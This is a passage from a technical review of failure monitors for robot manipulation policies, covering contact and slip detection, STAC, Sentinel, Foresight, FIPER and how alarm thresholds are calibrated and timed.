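The location of a contact can help distinguish a collision from contact the task requires. A force on the forearm loads the joints between it and the base but not the joints beyond it, so the last affected joint identifies the link that was touched. In the blocking test, the residuals correctly identified the fourth link. A robot doesn't need to touch anything with its elbow to close a drawer, so a low threshold for contacts there would cause few false alarms.

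Finding the exact contact point is harder. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a two-joint leg that moves in a plane. A contact has three unknowns (two force components and a position), but the joints provide only two measurements. The paper solves this by adding a force sensor at the leg's base.

A force sensor at the wrist can help separate the contacts. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) splits the estimated torque into two parts:

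τ_ext = τ_c + Jᵀ F_eff

F_eff is the force the wrist sensor measures at the robot's hand, and Jᵀ converts it into joint torques. Subtracting these torques leaves τ_c, the torque from contacts elsewhere on the arm. The framework uses the momentum observer to detect contact and has separate controllers for free motion and for contact, so it is an early example of a contact detector used alongside a learned policy.

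However, the subtraction also removes unintended contact at the hand. If the gripper slams a mug into the cabinet, the force passes through the wrist sensor and the detector treats it as expected. Many of the collisions that matter for household tasks happen at the hand, including the one where a gripper missed a mushroom and hit the table. To catch them, the monitor would need a limit on wrist force that still allows the robot to push the drawer.

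### Grip, slip and drops

Many grippers measure the distance between their fingers, so they can detect some failures. When the fingers close on a mug's rim, they stop a few millimetres apart. If they close completely, the grasp has missed, and if they suddenly close later, the robot has dropped the mug. One reading is enough to detect either failure, so a single-step threshold works well. Detecting a missed grasp is useful because the robot can try again, but a drop is detected only once the mug is already falling.

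The momentum observer is poor at detecting drops of light objects. A 300-gram mug weighs about 3 newtons and produces only 1.5 newton-metres of torque at an elbow half a metre away. With the thresholds from the blocking test, the observer would detect neither the lift nor the drop. At the wrist, where the threshold was 1.75 newton-metres, an object held 25 centimetres from the axis would have to weigh about 700 grams to register.

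Sensors in the fingertips can give an earlier signal. Two fingers can hold an object of weight W as long as

W ≤ 2μN

where N is the force with which each finger presses and μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ = 0.5, a mug that weighs 3 newtons needs at least 3 newtons per finger. If the grip weakens from 5 newtons by 1 newton per second, the slip starts after two seconds, and a monitor that tracks the grip force could raise an alarm well before then.

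The robot rarely knows the friction coefficient μ. If the mug is wet and μ is only 0.3, the mug starts to slip at 5 newtons per finger, a grip force that would look safe for a dry mug. The robot then has to detect the slip directly, for example from vibration or a shifting pressure pattern at the fingertips.

Once an object starts to slide, there may be very little time to react. Friction usually falls when sliding begins. If friction then supports 80% of a mug's weight, the mug accelerates downwards at about 2 metres per second squared and slides 2 centimetres in 0.14 seconds. If it supports 99%, the same slide takes 0.64 seconds. A two-second slide would require friction that matches the weight almost exactly, or soft fingertips that resist more as the mug moves faster.

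How useful the warning is therefore depends on what responds to it. A gripper that doubled its force 50 milliseconds after the slip began would stop the mug after about 3 millimetres in the 80% case. A monitor that waited an average of 254 milliseconds for the policy would respond after the mug had slid more than 6 centimetres, far enough to drop a mug held by the rim. A reflex in the gripper can respond in time to most slips, but a policy-based monitor can do so only for slow ones. Squeezing harder would, however, crush a fragile object such as a paper cup.

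Touch and torque sensing can be used together. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) uses a momentum observer to decide when each finger of a robot hand has landed on an object and when to start lifting. A finger counts as landed when its joints have almost stopped and the external torque is above a threshold. On the physical hand, a signal from the touch sensors is also sufficient. The same kind of residual that indicates a collision on the arm indicates intended contact here, so the monitor must take into account which part of the robot should be in contact.

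Accepting either signal makes the hand less likely to miss a contact but more likely to lift too soon. Lifting too soon matters more for drops, because a finger that hasn't touched the object can't hold it.

### A backup policy as a reflex

*AEGIS* reads the internal activations of SmolVLA, a VLA with 450 million parameters, and hands control to a larger policy with 4.14 billion when failure looks likely. The system doesn't react to force or touch, though the paper's full title calls it a "backup reflex".

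The handover is slow compared with a collision. To avoid reacting too early, the system never switches during the first 20% of a rollout, and after that it switches only at the end of the current 10-step action chunk. At 20 steps per second, the wait could be half a second. That delay is reasonable for the failures *AEGIS* targets, in which one mistimed grasp leads to further errors, but it would be too long for responding to a falling mug.

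The small policy failed on its own in 646 of the 700 simulated test rollouts. With the backup, about 65 of those 646 succeeded. Handing over a similar share of steps without using the activations rescued about 30, and handing over at random rescued about 33. So the timing of the handover mattered, although nine in ten failures remained.

The small policy succeeded in only 54 of the 700 rollouts, so false alarms could turn few successes into failures. They would do more harm with a better policy. *AEGIS* cites a language-model experiment in which interventions triggered by a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 reduced task success by 26 percentage points. The same risk applies to a collision reflex that stops the arm whenever it closes a drawer.

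### How STAC measures erratic motion

Erratic motion can be visible in the policy's plans before the robot touches anything. STAC, which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks whether plans change too much between inferences. It requires a policy that can produce different action chunks from the same input, such as the diffusion policies in their tests, which turn random noise into actions.

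In their simulated box-closing task, Close Box, the policy predicts 16 actions, the robot executes 4 of them, and then the policy predicts again. STAC works as follows:

1. At each inference, it samples 32 action chunks.
2. At the next inference, it samples another 32.
3. It takes the 12 future actions that both sets cover and measures how much the two distributions differ.
4. It adds this distance to the running sum for the rollout.
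5. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a fixed limit, the 95th percentile of the final sums from 50 successful rollouts.

One of the distances they use is the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a similarity between two action sequences x and y:

s(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β)

The similarity is 1 for identical sequences and approaches 0 for very different ones, with β setting how quickly it falls. If x and x′ come from the earlier set and y and y′ from the later one, the distance is

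D = E[s(x, x′)] + E[s(y, y′)] − 2E[s(x, y)]

where E stands for the average over pairs. The first two terms measure how similar the chunks are within each set, and the last measures how similar they are across the sets.

Suppose a kettle is in the way and the policy can steer left or right of it. Two chunks have a similarity of 1 if they go the same way and 0 otherwise.

| Earlier chunks | Later chunks | Distance D |
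|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

The first row shows why STAC samples so many chunks. If it sampled one chunk from each inference, half the comparisons would show a change of direction even though the policy's plans hadn't changed. Agia and colleagues tested a simpler distance, between the chunk the robot had been following and the closest one in the new set. When they changed the size of the box, this distance raised false alarms in 73% of successful rollouts.

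### Why STAC adds up the distances

Agia and colleagues use the running sum because it can detect both jitter, in which the distance is only slightly higher than usual throughout the rollout, and a policy that is inconsistent more often than normal.

An example illustrates both reasons. Suppose a normal rollout has 24 comparisons with a distance of 0.1 and one with a distance of 0.5, when the policy chooses a side of the kettle. The total is 2.9, below the alarm limit of 3.5. If jitter raises the 24 small distances to 0.13, the total rises to 3.62 and triggers an alarm. If the policy instead hesitates and produces four distances of 0.5, with the other 21 still at 0.1, the total is 4.1, which also triggers an alarm. No single distance in the second case exceeds the 0.5 seen in a normal rollout, so a single-step threshold set high enough to avoid false alarms would miss it.

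The sum does worse when the policy suddenly reverses. Suppose the distance is 0.1 for five comparisons, then jumps to 2 because the policy switches from left to right just before the kettle. A single-step threshold of 1 would trigger an alarm at once. The sum would be only 2.5, and if the distances then returned to 0.1, it would take another 11 comparisons to pass 3.5. In Close Box, where the policy makes a new prediction every 0.8 seconds, that is almost 9 seconds.

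STAC therefore departs from the rule about failures but is consistent with the statistics behind it. Agia and colleagues class both jitter and sudden reversals as erratic failures, but STAC's summed score suits only jitter and repeated hesitation. They say they want to catch erratic behaviour as quickly as possible, which would favour a single-step threshold for reversals.

Their experiments don't show whether summing the distances works better than a single-step threshold. They also summed the scores of the competing methods, except the vision-language models, so the tests compare different scores rather than different ways of using one score. Their argument for summing is plausible, but they report no test of the two rules on the same distances.

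STAC also excludes the commands that open and close the gripper, because its distance measure is poorly suited to yes-or-no commands. If the policy's plans differ only in when to let go, STAC can't detect the difference. In the task where two robots cover an object with a cloth, they usually fail by releasing the cloth too soon, and STAC detected only 12% of the failures. Agia and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to the consistency of the policy's plans.

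### The Close Box results

In Close Box, two robots have 24 seconds to fold in three lids. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes and proportions.

| | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Average alarm time in failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar boxes | 100% | 94% | 7.2 s |
| Unfamiliar boxes | 99% | 93% | 14.7 s |
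| Both | 99% | 94% | not reported |

These are strong results for a monitor calibrated only on successes, but other scores did almost as well. One, which measured how badly the policy's network removed noise from its own actions, detected every failure and raised no alarm in 91% of successes. Its overall accuracy was 94%, compared with 96% for STAC. STAC's advantage was clearer in PushT, a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and many solutions are possible. STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90% on that task.

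Agia and colleagues also manually removed successful rollouts with jitter or other unacceptable behaviour from the calibration data, since a rollout that closed the box but damaged its lids would have led the monitor to accept such damage. The guarantee on false alarms therefore covers only successful rollouts without such behaviour.

On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successes. The researchers had only 10 successful rollouts for calibration, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%.

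### Whether the alarm comes before the collision

The typical erratic failure in Close Box is a collision with the box or its lids, so an alarm at 7.2 seconds is useful only if the collision comes later. Agia and colleagues don't report the times of the collisions. They count a rollout as failed if the task is incomplete at the time limit, and they measure alarm times from the start of the rollout. An alarm at 14.7 seconds comes more than 9 seconds before the time limit, but it could come after a collision has already damaged a lid.

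STAC makes a comparison only every 0.8 seconds, which makes collisions harder to prevent. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 20 centimetres in that time. If the policy's planned actions change when the arm is 10 centimetres from the box, the robot can hit the box before the next comparison, whatever the alarm rule.

No alarm stopped a robot in these tests, because the researchers recorded complete rollouts and ran the detectors on them afterwards. They write that their approach is meant to detect failures as they occur, not predict them. The abstract of Agia's 2026 dissertation, which includes the same work, describes the monitors as detecting "impending failures". Both descriptions can be correct if failure means missing the time limit, but the first is safer to rely on for someone who wants to prevent a collision.

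Replanning more often would speed up most monitors, but it can weaken one that looks for differences between consecutive plans, such as STAC. When Agia and colleagues reduced the number of actions that the robot executed between inferences in PushT from 8 to 4 and then to 2, the share of failures that STAC detected fell from 95% to 78% and then to 61%. They suggest that so little changes between two close inferences that even a failing policy makes similar predictions.

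STAC did less well in later tests. When Xu and colleagues tested it with its fixed limit in 2025, the average alarm came after the average task completion time. Podolinsky and colleagues tested it in five unfamiliar settings in 2026, and its early-detection score was close to guessing in two of them.

Both groups used different policies and tasks from the 2024 study, so their results don't contradict the Close Box results. But the new results make it unsafe to assume that STAC will warn of a collision on another robot. Researchers with recorded rollouts could test the alarm rule directly by marking the time of each collision and applying a single-step threshold, a CUSUM and the running sum to the same distances.

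## How are stalls, loops and growing position error detected?

To detect a stall or a loop, a monitor needs a score that measures progress on the task. A stalled policy often keeps making the same plan, so a score for inconsistent actions stays low even when the monitor sums it over a long period. A time limit eventually catches every stall, and an estimate of progress can trigger the alarm earlier. For growing position error, the latest measurement is often enough because it already includes the earlier errors.

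### Why action consistency misses confident failures

STAC adds up the disagreements between successive action chunks, so a stalled arm can get a lower alarm score than a working one. If the arm stops in front of the drawer and its policy outputs almost the same chunk every time, each comparison might add 0.02 to the score instead of the usual 0.1. With an alarm limit of 3.5, a working arm would reach the limit after about 35 comparisons and the stalled arm after about 175.

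An alarm for unusually low disagreement wouldn't solve this, because an arm that moves steadily towards the drawer is consistent too.

Agia and colleagues tested STAC under conditions that mainly caused confident failures. STAC detected 44% of the failures overall and 65% in the box-closing task. The 65% may include some erratic failures, because the researchers selected conditions rather than individual rollouts.

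STAC did worse when Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) later tested it in *Progress Probes P²*. On 600 simulated rollouts of π0.5, half of them failures, its AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The team hadn't selected the rollouts for confident failures, so the problem isn't limited to tests designed to expose it.

### Time limits

A time limit is an accumulated score that grows by one at every step, whatever the robot does. Engineers can calibrate it like any other score. With 50 successful rollouts and a 5% false-alarm target, the limit is their 49th shortest duration. If that is 20 seconds and the arm stalls after 5 seconds, the alarm comes 15 seconds after the stall.

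The typical false alarm is raised on a rollout that succeeds slowly. Calibration can underestimate how common these false alarms are if the experimenters stopped every rollout at 24 seconds, because attempts that would have succeeded later count as failures.

The timer also needs a signal when the task is finished. A simulator can supply it from the mug's recorded position, but a real robot needs a separate check, such as a camera above the drawer.

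Separate time limits for each stage of the task give earlier alarms. If the arm normally grasps the mug within 4 seconds, a stall during the grasp triggers an alarm at 4 seconds instead of 20. But four stages with a 5% target each could interrupt up to 20% of successful rollouts. A target of 1.25% per stage would limit this to 5%, but calibration would require at least 79 successes. A method that needs only 19 is to divide each stage's duration by its average in other rollouts and calibrate on the largest ratio in each rollout.

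### Distance to the goal and learned progress

A more direct measure is the distance from the mug to its goal:

d_t = ‖x_t − x_goal‖

The monitor raises an alarm if the distance d_t hasn't fallen by a set amount over the last few seconds. This is a trend-based score, and detours cause its false alarms. The arm may have to lift the mug over a kettle or put it down to open the drawer, and the distance doesn't fall while it does so.

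A learned estimate can take such detours into account. Bhardwaj and colleagues label each step t of a successful demonstration of length T with the share of time remaining:

ζ_t = 1 − t/T

They then fit a linear function that estimates this share from π0.5's internal activations. The failure score is the difference between the estimate ζ̂_t and the share that would normally remain at that time, where μ is the average length of a successful demonstration:

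s_t = ζ̂_t − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose μ is 40 steps and the arm stalls at step 16 with 60% of the task remaining. The score is then 0. If the estimate of the remaining fraction stays at 0.6, the score rises by 1/40 per step and passes a threshold of 0.25 just after step 26.

The alarm rule here is a single-step threshold, although the failure is gradual. It works because the robot's lag accumulates in the score itself.

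The formula also imposes a time limit, because the score passes 0.25 after step 50 even if the estimate falls to zero. Slow robots trigger the alarm much earlier. An arm working steadily at half speed has a score of t/80, so it triggers the alarm after step 20, although it would finish the task at step 80.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on real tasks. SAFE scored higher in the same simulated tests, from 0.803 to 0.930, although they describe their results as matching or exceeding monitors such as SAFE. The progress estimate's main advantage is that it needs only successful rollouts for training, whereas SAFE also learned from 300 failed ones.

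### What progress estimates get wrong

Elapsed time is a poor label for progress. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) points out that some short steps advance the task a lot, while some long ones contribute little. An arm might spend ten seconds lining up with the drawer handle and one second opening the drawer. The paper instead defines progress as the share of steps completed, but this share doesn't change during a step, so a stall looks like normal work until the step has taken unusually long.

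Different stages can also look alike. A closed drawer looks the same before and after the robot puts the mug inside. If an estimator finds 5% and 95% progress equally likely, its average is 50%, which is wrong in both cases. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an estimator that uses earlier images as well as the current one and outputs a probability for each level of progress. The estimator then picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate, so after an estimate of 90% it picks 95% rather than 5%. An early mistake can persist because each estimate depends on the previous one.

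Progress can also fall without the task failing. Wang and colleagues collected 3,156 episodes in which a real robot handled parcels or medicine bottles, and they marked errors such as empty grasps and drops. In the bottle task, the 400 marked errors lasted 1.8 seconds on average. Every episode ended in success, so a monitor that raised an alarm at each setback would have raised only false alarms. For the same reason, the data can't show how many real failures a monitor would catch if it waited longer before raising an alarm.

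A robot's own predictions of progress can be badly wrong during a stall. *Stuck in Place* (2026) studies simulated robots that push a block to a target. They choose actions with a world model, a network that predicts how an action will change the scene, rather than with a VLA. The paper counts a failure as a stall if the block moves less than 5 pixels and turns less than 5 degrees between planning steps 20 and 30.

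In four of the settings, at least 97% of failures were stalls. During these stalls, the world model predicted that each action chunk would make progress, but the actual progress was zero. A monitor that used only these predictions would have missed the stalls, but one that compared predicted with measured progress could have caught them.

The same experiments show why a monitor should track the object as well as the robot. In most settings, the robot was nearly motionless in 69 to 96% of failures. When the researchers added speckled noise to the images, that share was only 19%. Almost all of these failures were still stalls, but the robot usually kept moving while the block stayed in place.

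### Returns to earlier states

To detect a loop, a monitor can store a description x of the arm and the objects at each step and look for returns. The robot has returned to an earlier state x_s at time t if

‖x_t − x_s‖ < r, and ‖x_u − x_s‖ > R for some time u between s and t

where R is larger than r. The condition with R requires the robot to have left the earlier state, which separates a loop from a stall. The monitor counts the returns and raises an alarm after a set number, so the count is an accumulated score.

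Tasks with repeated steps cause false alarms. If the arm has to put three mugs in the drawer, it returns to the drawer three times and makes progress each time. Including the mugs' positions in x prevents these false alarms, because one more mug has moved each time the arm returns. But a gripper that keeps missing may also nudge the mug by a few millimetres, so r has to be large enough that states differing only by a nudge count as the same.

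Successful retries are harder to handle. Suppose each attempt to grasp the mug independently has a 50% chance of success. An alarm after three misses would interrupt 12.5% of rollouts, all of which would eventually have succeeded. Waiting for five misses reduces this to 3.1%, but at 4 seconds per attempt the alarm comes after 20 seconds.

### How small errors compound

A policy that learns from demonstrations is trained only on the situations its demonstrators got into. A small mistake can take the robot into a slightly unfamiliar situation, where another mistake is more likely.

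A simple calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with a probability of at most ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and that after its first mistake it does everything wrong until the end. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 wrong steps in a rollout of T steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

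This is the quadratic bound, often given in the looser form εT². With ε = 0.001, the tighter form allows about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step rollout and 20 in a 200-step rollout.

The bound limits how long the robot spends off course, not its chance of failing. The chance of at least one mistake is at most εT, and doubling the length of the rollout only doubles this limit, from 10% to 20% in this example.

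The quadratic growth also depends on the robot never recovering. If it always gets back to a familiar situation within u steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most about εTu. With u = 5, that is about 0.5 wrong steps in a 100-step run and 1 in a 200-step run. The quadratic bound describes the worst case, although Agia and colleagues write that a policy's prediction error increases quadratically in the situations its own actions create.

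Calibrating STAC on demonstrations instead of the policy's own successful rollouts significantly increased false alarms. Even a successful policy strays from the demonstrations, and the monitor flagged this as failure. The progress estimate of Bhardwaj and colleagues may have the same problem, because they set its threshold on held-out demonstrations.

### Expected and actual positions

Small position errors add up faster when they are all in the same direction. If each action chunk moves the mug 1 millimetre too far to the left, the error after 100 chunks is 10 centimetres. If each 1-millimetre error is randomly to the left or right, the errors partly cancel and the typical total is 1 centimetre.

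Camera images normally let the policy correct such errors. If each chunk adds 1 millimetre of leftward error and the policy removes 20% of the existing error, the error levels off at 5 millimetres. When the arm's elbow blocks the camera, the corrections stop and the error again grows by 1 millimetre per chunk.

A monitor can measure the gap between the expected and the actual position:

e_t = ‖p_actual(t) − p_expected(t)‖

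The easiest expected position to obtain is the one the policy commanded. A large gap between the commanded and measured positions means that the arm can't follow its commands, perhaps because the drawer is jammed. Normal delays can also cause a gap, and so a false alarm. For example, an arm that moves at 0.25 metres per second and follows its commands 0.1 seconds late is always 2.5 centimetres behind. Comparing its position with the command from 0.1 seconds earlier removes this gap.

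This check misses a policy that commands the wrong position. If the policy steers the mug 3 centimetres too far left, the arm follows and the gap stays at zero. The gap also stays at zero if the joint sensors are wrong, because the robot's controller relies on the same sensors.

To catch these errors, the monitor needs an independent measurement, such as a camera's estimate of the mug's position relative to the drawer. It can compare that estimate with the range of positions at the same stage of successful rollouts, but this comparison is likely to cause false alarms when the mug starts in an unusual place or the arm takes a different but equally good route around the kettle.

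### Sentinel's video monitor

Sentinel uses a vision-language model to catch the failures that STAC misses. The model receives the camera frames so far, about one per second, with a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. The prompt instructs it to write and answer questions about what has happened, compare the elapsed time with the limit, and end with "ok" or "failure". Because the robot moves slowly, the prompt also instructs the model to answer "failure" only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time.

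In Close Box, a simulated box-closing task, GPT-4o raised a false alarm in every successful rollout when given only the latest image. With video, it raised false alarms in 9% of them. Agia and colleagues explain that the model couldn't locate the box's lids in the single image, so it couldn't detect that the robots had closed them and classified the task as failed when the time limit arrived.

The benefit of video depends on the task and the model:

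| Task and model | Successes without an alarm, one image | Successes without an alarm, video |
|---|---|---|
| Close Box, GPT-4o | 0% | 91% |
| Close Box, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 35% |
| Cover Object, GPT-4o | 7% | 5% |
| Cover Object, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 84% |

In Cover Object, the last image shows whether the cloth is over the box, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained little from the video. GPT-4o misread the videos of this task and flagged almost every success as a failure. The 91% therefore applies to one model on one task.

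The alarms also came late. In the Close Box test with confident failures, GPT-4o detected 88% of failures from video and raised false alarms in 11% of successes. With unfamiliar boxes, its average alarm came at 22.0 seconds, and the time limit was 24 seconds. Because failure here means not finishing by the limit, a timer in the simulator would have caught every failure at the limit without any false alarms.

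Even the 2 seconds are doubtful, because the alarm times don't seem to include GPT-4o's response time, which averaged 14 seconds in 2024. The latest alarms come at 23.2 seconds, exactly when the robot makes its last inference. With the delay added, most answers would arrive after the time limit.

This is partly because the researchers queried the model only twice per rollout. More frequent queries could catch a stall sooner, but each would add another chance of a false alarm. A slow video monitor is more useful in tasks that last minutes, where waiting for a timer would waste much more time.

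### Vision-language monitors in 2026

Newer monitors respond faster. *Guardian*, a model with 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on robot failures, takes 4.3 seconds on an Nvidia H100 graphics card if it writes out its reasoning, and 0.68 seconds if it answers directly. Writing out the reasoning raises its average accuracy on completed subtasks only from 81% to 83%. These times aren't directly comparable with Sentinel's 14 seconds, because *Guardian* runs locally and compares images from before and after a subtask instead of processing a video.

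*Guardian* judged 77 to 86% of subtasks correctly on three sets of real-world images from outside its training data. GPT-4o scored 77 to 80% with an ordinary prompt and 66 to 80% with Sentinel's prompt. Sentinel's list of questions therefore didn't help in these tests, although it might be more useful for video.

*Guardian* should be able to detect a stall, because its training data include examples in which the end image is a copy of the start image. But it checks a subtask only after the subtask ends. A stalled VLA doesn't signal the end of a subtask, so a timer would have to trigger the check.

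Some confident failures don't involve a stall. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model to recognise sensible behaviour that doesn't match the instruction, such as turning a block right instead of left. A timer wouldn't catch such an error if the robot finished the wrong task quickly. The model classified 90% of simulated trajectories and 74% of real ones correctly. Because it classifies whole trajectories, these results don't show how early a monitor could raise the alarm.

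### Foresight and long tasks

In a long task, the same image can mean different things. A mug on the table is normal before the grasp, but after the arm has lifted its gripper it means that the grasp has failed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, therefore score the whole history of a rollout:

1. A world model takes eight recent camera frames and the policy's next action chunk, and outputs a list of numbers that describes the scene it expects.
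2. A small transformer network reads all of these descriptions so far and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1.
3. The monitor raises an alarm when the latest score exceeds a time-varying threshold calibrated on successful rollouts.

This monitor's transformer learns from successful and failed rollouts which of the world model's predictions tend to precede failure. It therefore doesn't assume that optimistic predictions are correct, as the planners in *Stuck in Place* do. The only label it needs is the final outcome of each rollout.

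The table gives balanced accuracy, with AUROC in brackets. The version without memory scores each step separately.

| Benchmark | Average steps in a successful rollout | Foresight | Foresight without memory | SAFE-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 (0.89) | 0.80 (0.88) | 0.88 (0.91) |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 (0.84) | 0.71 (0.70) | 0.74 (0.82) |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 (0.76) | 0.56 (0.73) | 0.64 (0.72) |

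Memory made more difference on real robots. In four settings, Foresight's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.93 with memory and between 0.50 and 0.59, close to guessing, without it. This supports the idea that long tasks require evidence from earlier steps. But that evidence enters through the transformer, and the alarm rule still uses only the latest score.

The balanced accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic because Zhang and colleagues chose the false-alarm target that gave each method its best result on each benchmark. For Foresight these targets were 2%, 2% and 20%. A 2% target requires at least 49 successes for calibration, but their data splits left only about 25 on LIBERO-Long and 10 on ManiSkill-Long, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't hold there. The AUROC figures avoid this problem, and on that measure Foresight has a smaller lead over SAFE-LSTM on the two longer benchmarks and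 none on LIBERO-Long.

Foresight takes 184 milliseconds to compute each score on an Nvidia H200 graphics card, and almost all of that time is spent running the world model. This is fast enough for detecting a stall, but it is less clear how well Foresight detects stalls, because Zhang and colleagues don't report results by type of failure or say how soon the alarms come. Their examples of detected failures are a dropped book, a cube that the robot failed to stack, and missed grasps of a hot dog and a banana.

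### Slow successes and stalls

A robot that recovers from a mistake can look like one that is failing. Zhang and colleagues trained the Foresight monitor on rollouts of the ACT policy and tested it on π0.5, where its AUROC was only 0.56. When they trained it on π0.5 and tested it on ACT, the AUROC was 0.94. They suggest that this is because π0.5 recovers from mistakes more often than ACT. In one task, the robot has to pick up a toy lion and then a banana. If π0.5 misses the lion, it may pick up the banana and then go back for the lion. If such misses always ended in failure in the ACT training rollouts, the monitor may classify this recovery as a failure.

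A slow success and a stall can look identical at any one moment, so a monitor has to measure the rate of progress. It can then predict when the robot will finish:

finishing time = current time + remaining share / rate of progress

Suppose half of the task remains after 12 seconds, and the time limit is 24 seconds. If the arm completes 5% of the task per second, it will finish at 22 seconds. At 2.5% per second, it will finish at 32 seconds and miss the limit without stalling. Whether this should raise an alarm depends on why there is a limit. On a production line, a late finish may hold up the next part, but someone who just wants the mug put away would probably let the arm continue.

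Measuring the rate of progress takes time because the estimates are noisy. Suppose the monitor gets an estimate every 400 milliseconds, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An arm that completes 2.5% of the task per second gains 1 point per estimate. A line fitted to 11 estimates, collected over 4 seconds, has a slope with a standard deviation of 0.48 points per estimate. The arm's rate is then about two standard deviations above zero, just enough to distinguish it from a stall. An arm four times slower would need about 10 seconds, and correlated errors would lengthen both waits.

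Engineers could also calibrate on pauses. For each successful rollout, they would record the longest time the robot went without clearly exceeding its best progress so far. If the second longest of 50 such times is 5 seconds, the monitor raises an alarm after 5 seconds without a new best. This would detect stalls and loops without flagging an arm that is slow but keeps making progress. But if the progress estimate doesn't check which mug the arm is holding, the alarm would miss an arm that steadily puts the wrong one in the drawer.

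## Can one monitor catch both kinds?

Engineers can try to catch both gradual and abrupt failures by running separate detectors and combining their alarms with a rule, or by training a single score that keeps a memory of earlier steps and also responds to the latest one. Separate detectors can catch more failures than either does alone, but false alarms become more common because an alarm from either one stops the robot. Learned scores with memory do well in several tests, but none gives separate results for drops and stalls, so nobody has shown that one score catches both.

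### Sentinel's either-detector rule

Sentinel stops the robot when either STAC or the vision-language model raises an alarm. Agia and colleagues tested the pair under conditions where the robot mostly fails by not making progress. STAC alone caught 44% of those failures. The two detectors together caught 93%, with a false-alarm rate 7 percentage points higher.

The combination did worse than STAC alone where STAC was already strong. In the box-closing task, where most failures were erratic, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successes. Adding GPT-4o brought these figures to 100% and 13%, so overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. GPT-4o alone raised false alarms in 9% of successes. The two detectors raised false alarms on the same rollout in only about 2% of successes, since the combined rate would have been 15% with no overlap.

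On the real chair-pushing task, with 10 successes and 10 failures, STAC missed two failures and GPT-4o missed one. They missed different failures, so Sentinel caught all ten, with one false alarm. This is a good result, but the test was so small that a monitor that catches 74% of failures in the long run would still catch all ten about 5% of the time.

The 5% false-alarm target applies only to STAC. GPT-4o has no threshold to calibrate, so the combination has no guarantee.

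### FIPER's both-scores rule

FIPER, the monitor of Römer and colleagues, normally raises an alarm only when two scores are both high. One score measures how unfamiliar the scene is. A network with fixed random weights turns the policy's internal representation of the scene into a list of numbers, and a second network is trained on successful rollouts to predict that list. The score is the second network's prediction error, which is usually larger in unfamiliar scenes.

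The other score measures uncertainty in the actions. The policy samples many action chunks for the same scene. The score is high if they are widely scattered and lower if they form a few clear groups, such as one to the left of a kettle and one to the right. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps.

Requiring both scores to cross their thresholds reduces false alarms, because neither an unfamiliar but harmless scene nor a moment of hesitation is enough to trigger an alarm. It also keeps the guarantee simple, because the two scores can't both cross more often than either one does, so each can use the full 5% target.

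The table gives averages over five tasks. The alarm time is a share of the time limit.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Set separately at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores | Fixed | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either score | Set separately at each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
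| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Either score | Fixed | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

Römer and colleagues emphasise that FIPER caught 91% of failures, but it also raised false alarms in more than a third of successful rollouts. That result used a threshold that limits false alarms at each step separately, so the guarantee for the whole rollout doesn't apply. With the conformal band, which does have the guarantee, FIPER caught 72% of failures. Its false-alarm rate was still 16%, above the average target of 5.5%, probably because the tests included altered scenes.

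Römer and colleagues prefer the either-score rule when failures are dangerous or expensive, and they recommend the fixed threshold for those cases. In these tests, that combination would have interrupted 57% of successful rollouts. That might be acceptable if the robot only slows down after an alarm, but not if someone has to come and check it each time.

A rule that raises an alarm only when both scores are high also assumes that a failure raises both. If the policy freezes in front of the drawer and its sampled actions barely differ, the uncertainty score would probably stay low, and FIPER would then miss the stall however unfamiliar the scene looked. So if each detector misses one kind of failure, then of the two rules, only the one that accepts an alarm from either detector can catch both kinds.

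Römer and colleagues also compared their short window with other ways of using the scores, including adding them up from the start of the rollout. The full sum could raise accuracy, but its alarms came much later. It did best on tasks where failed rollouts lasted much longer than successful ones, which suggests that it was partly measuring how long the rollout had run.

Using only the latest score caused false alarms in most successful rollouts and raised alarms only slightly earlier. Some of those false alarms come from the calibration, because the test used the threshold that limits false alarms at each step separately. The result is therefore weaker evidence against single-step thresholds than it looks. Neither comparison separates abrupt failures from gradual ones.

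### VLA-FAIL's smoothed and unsmoothed scores

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) combines two scores and raises an alarm when either one is too high. The feature score measures how far the policy's last-layer features are from those in the training data, using only the latest inference. The action score compares the overlapping parts of successive action chunks, as STAC does, but needs only one chunk per inference. It divides the disagreement by the robot's speed, because a difference of a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement.

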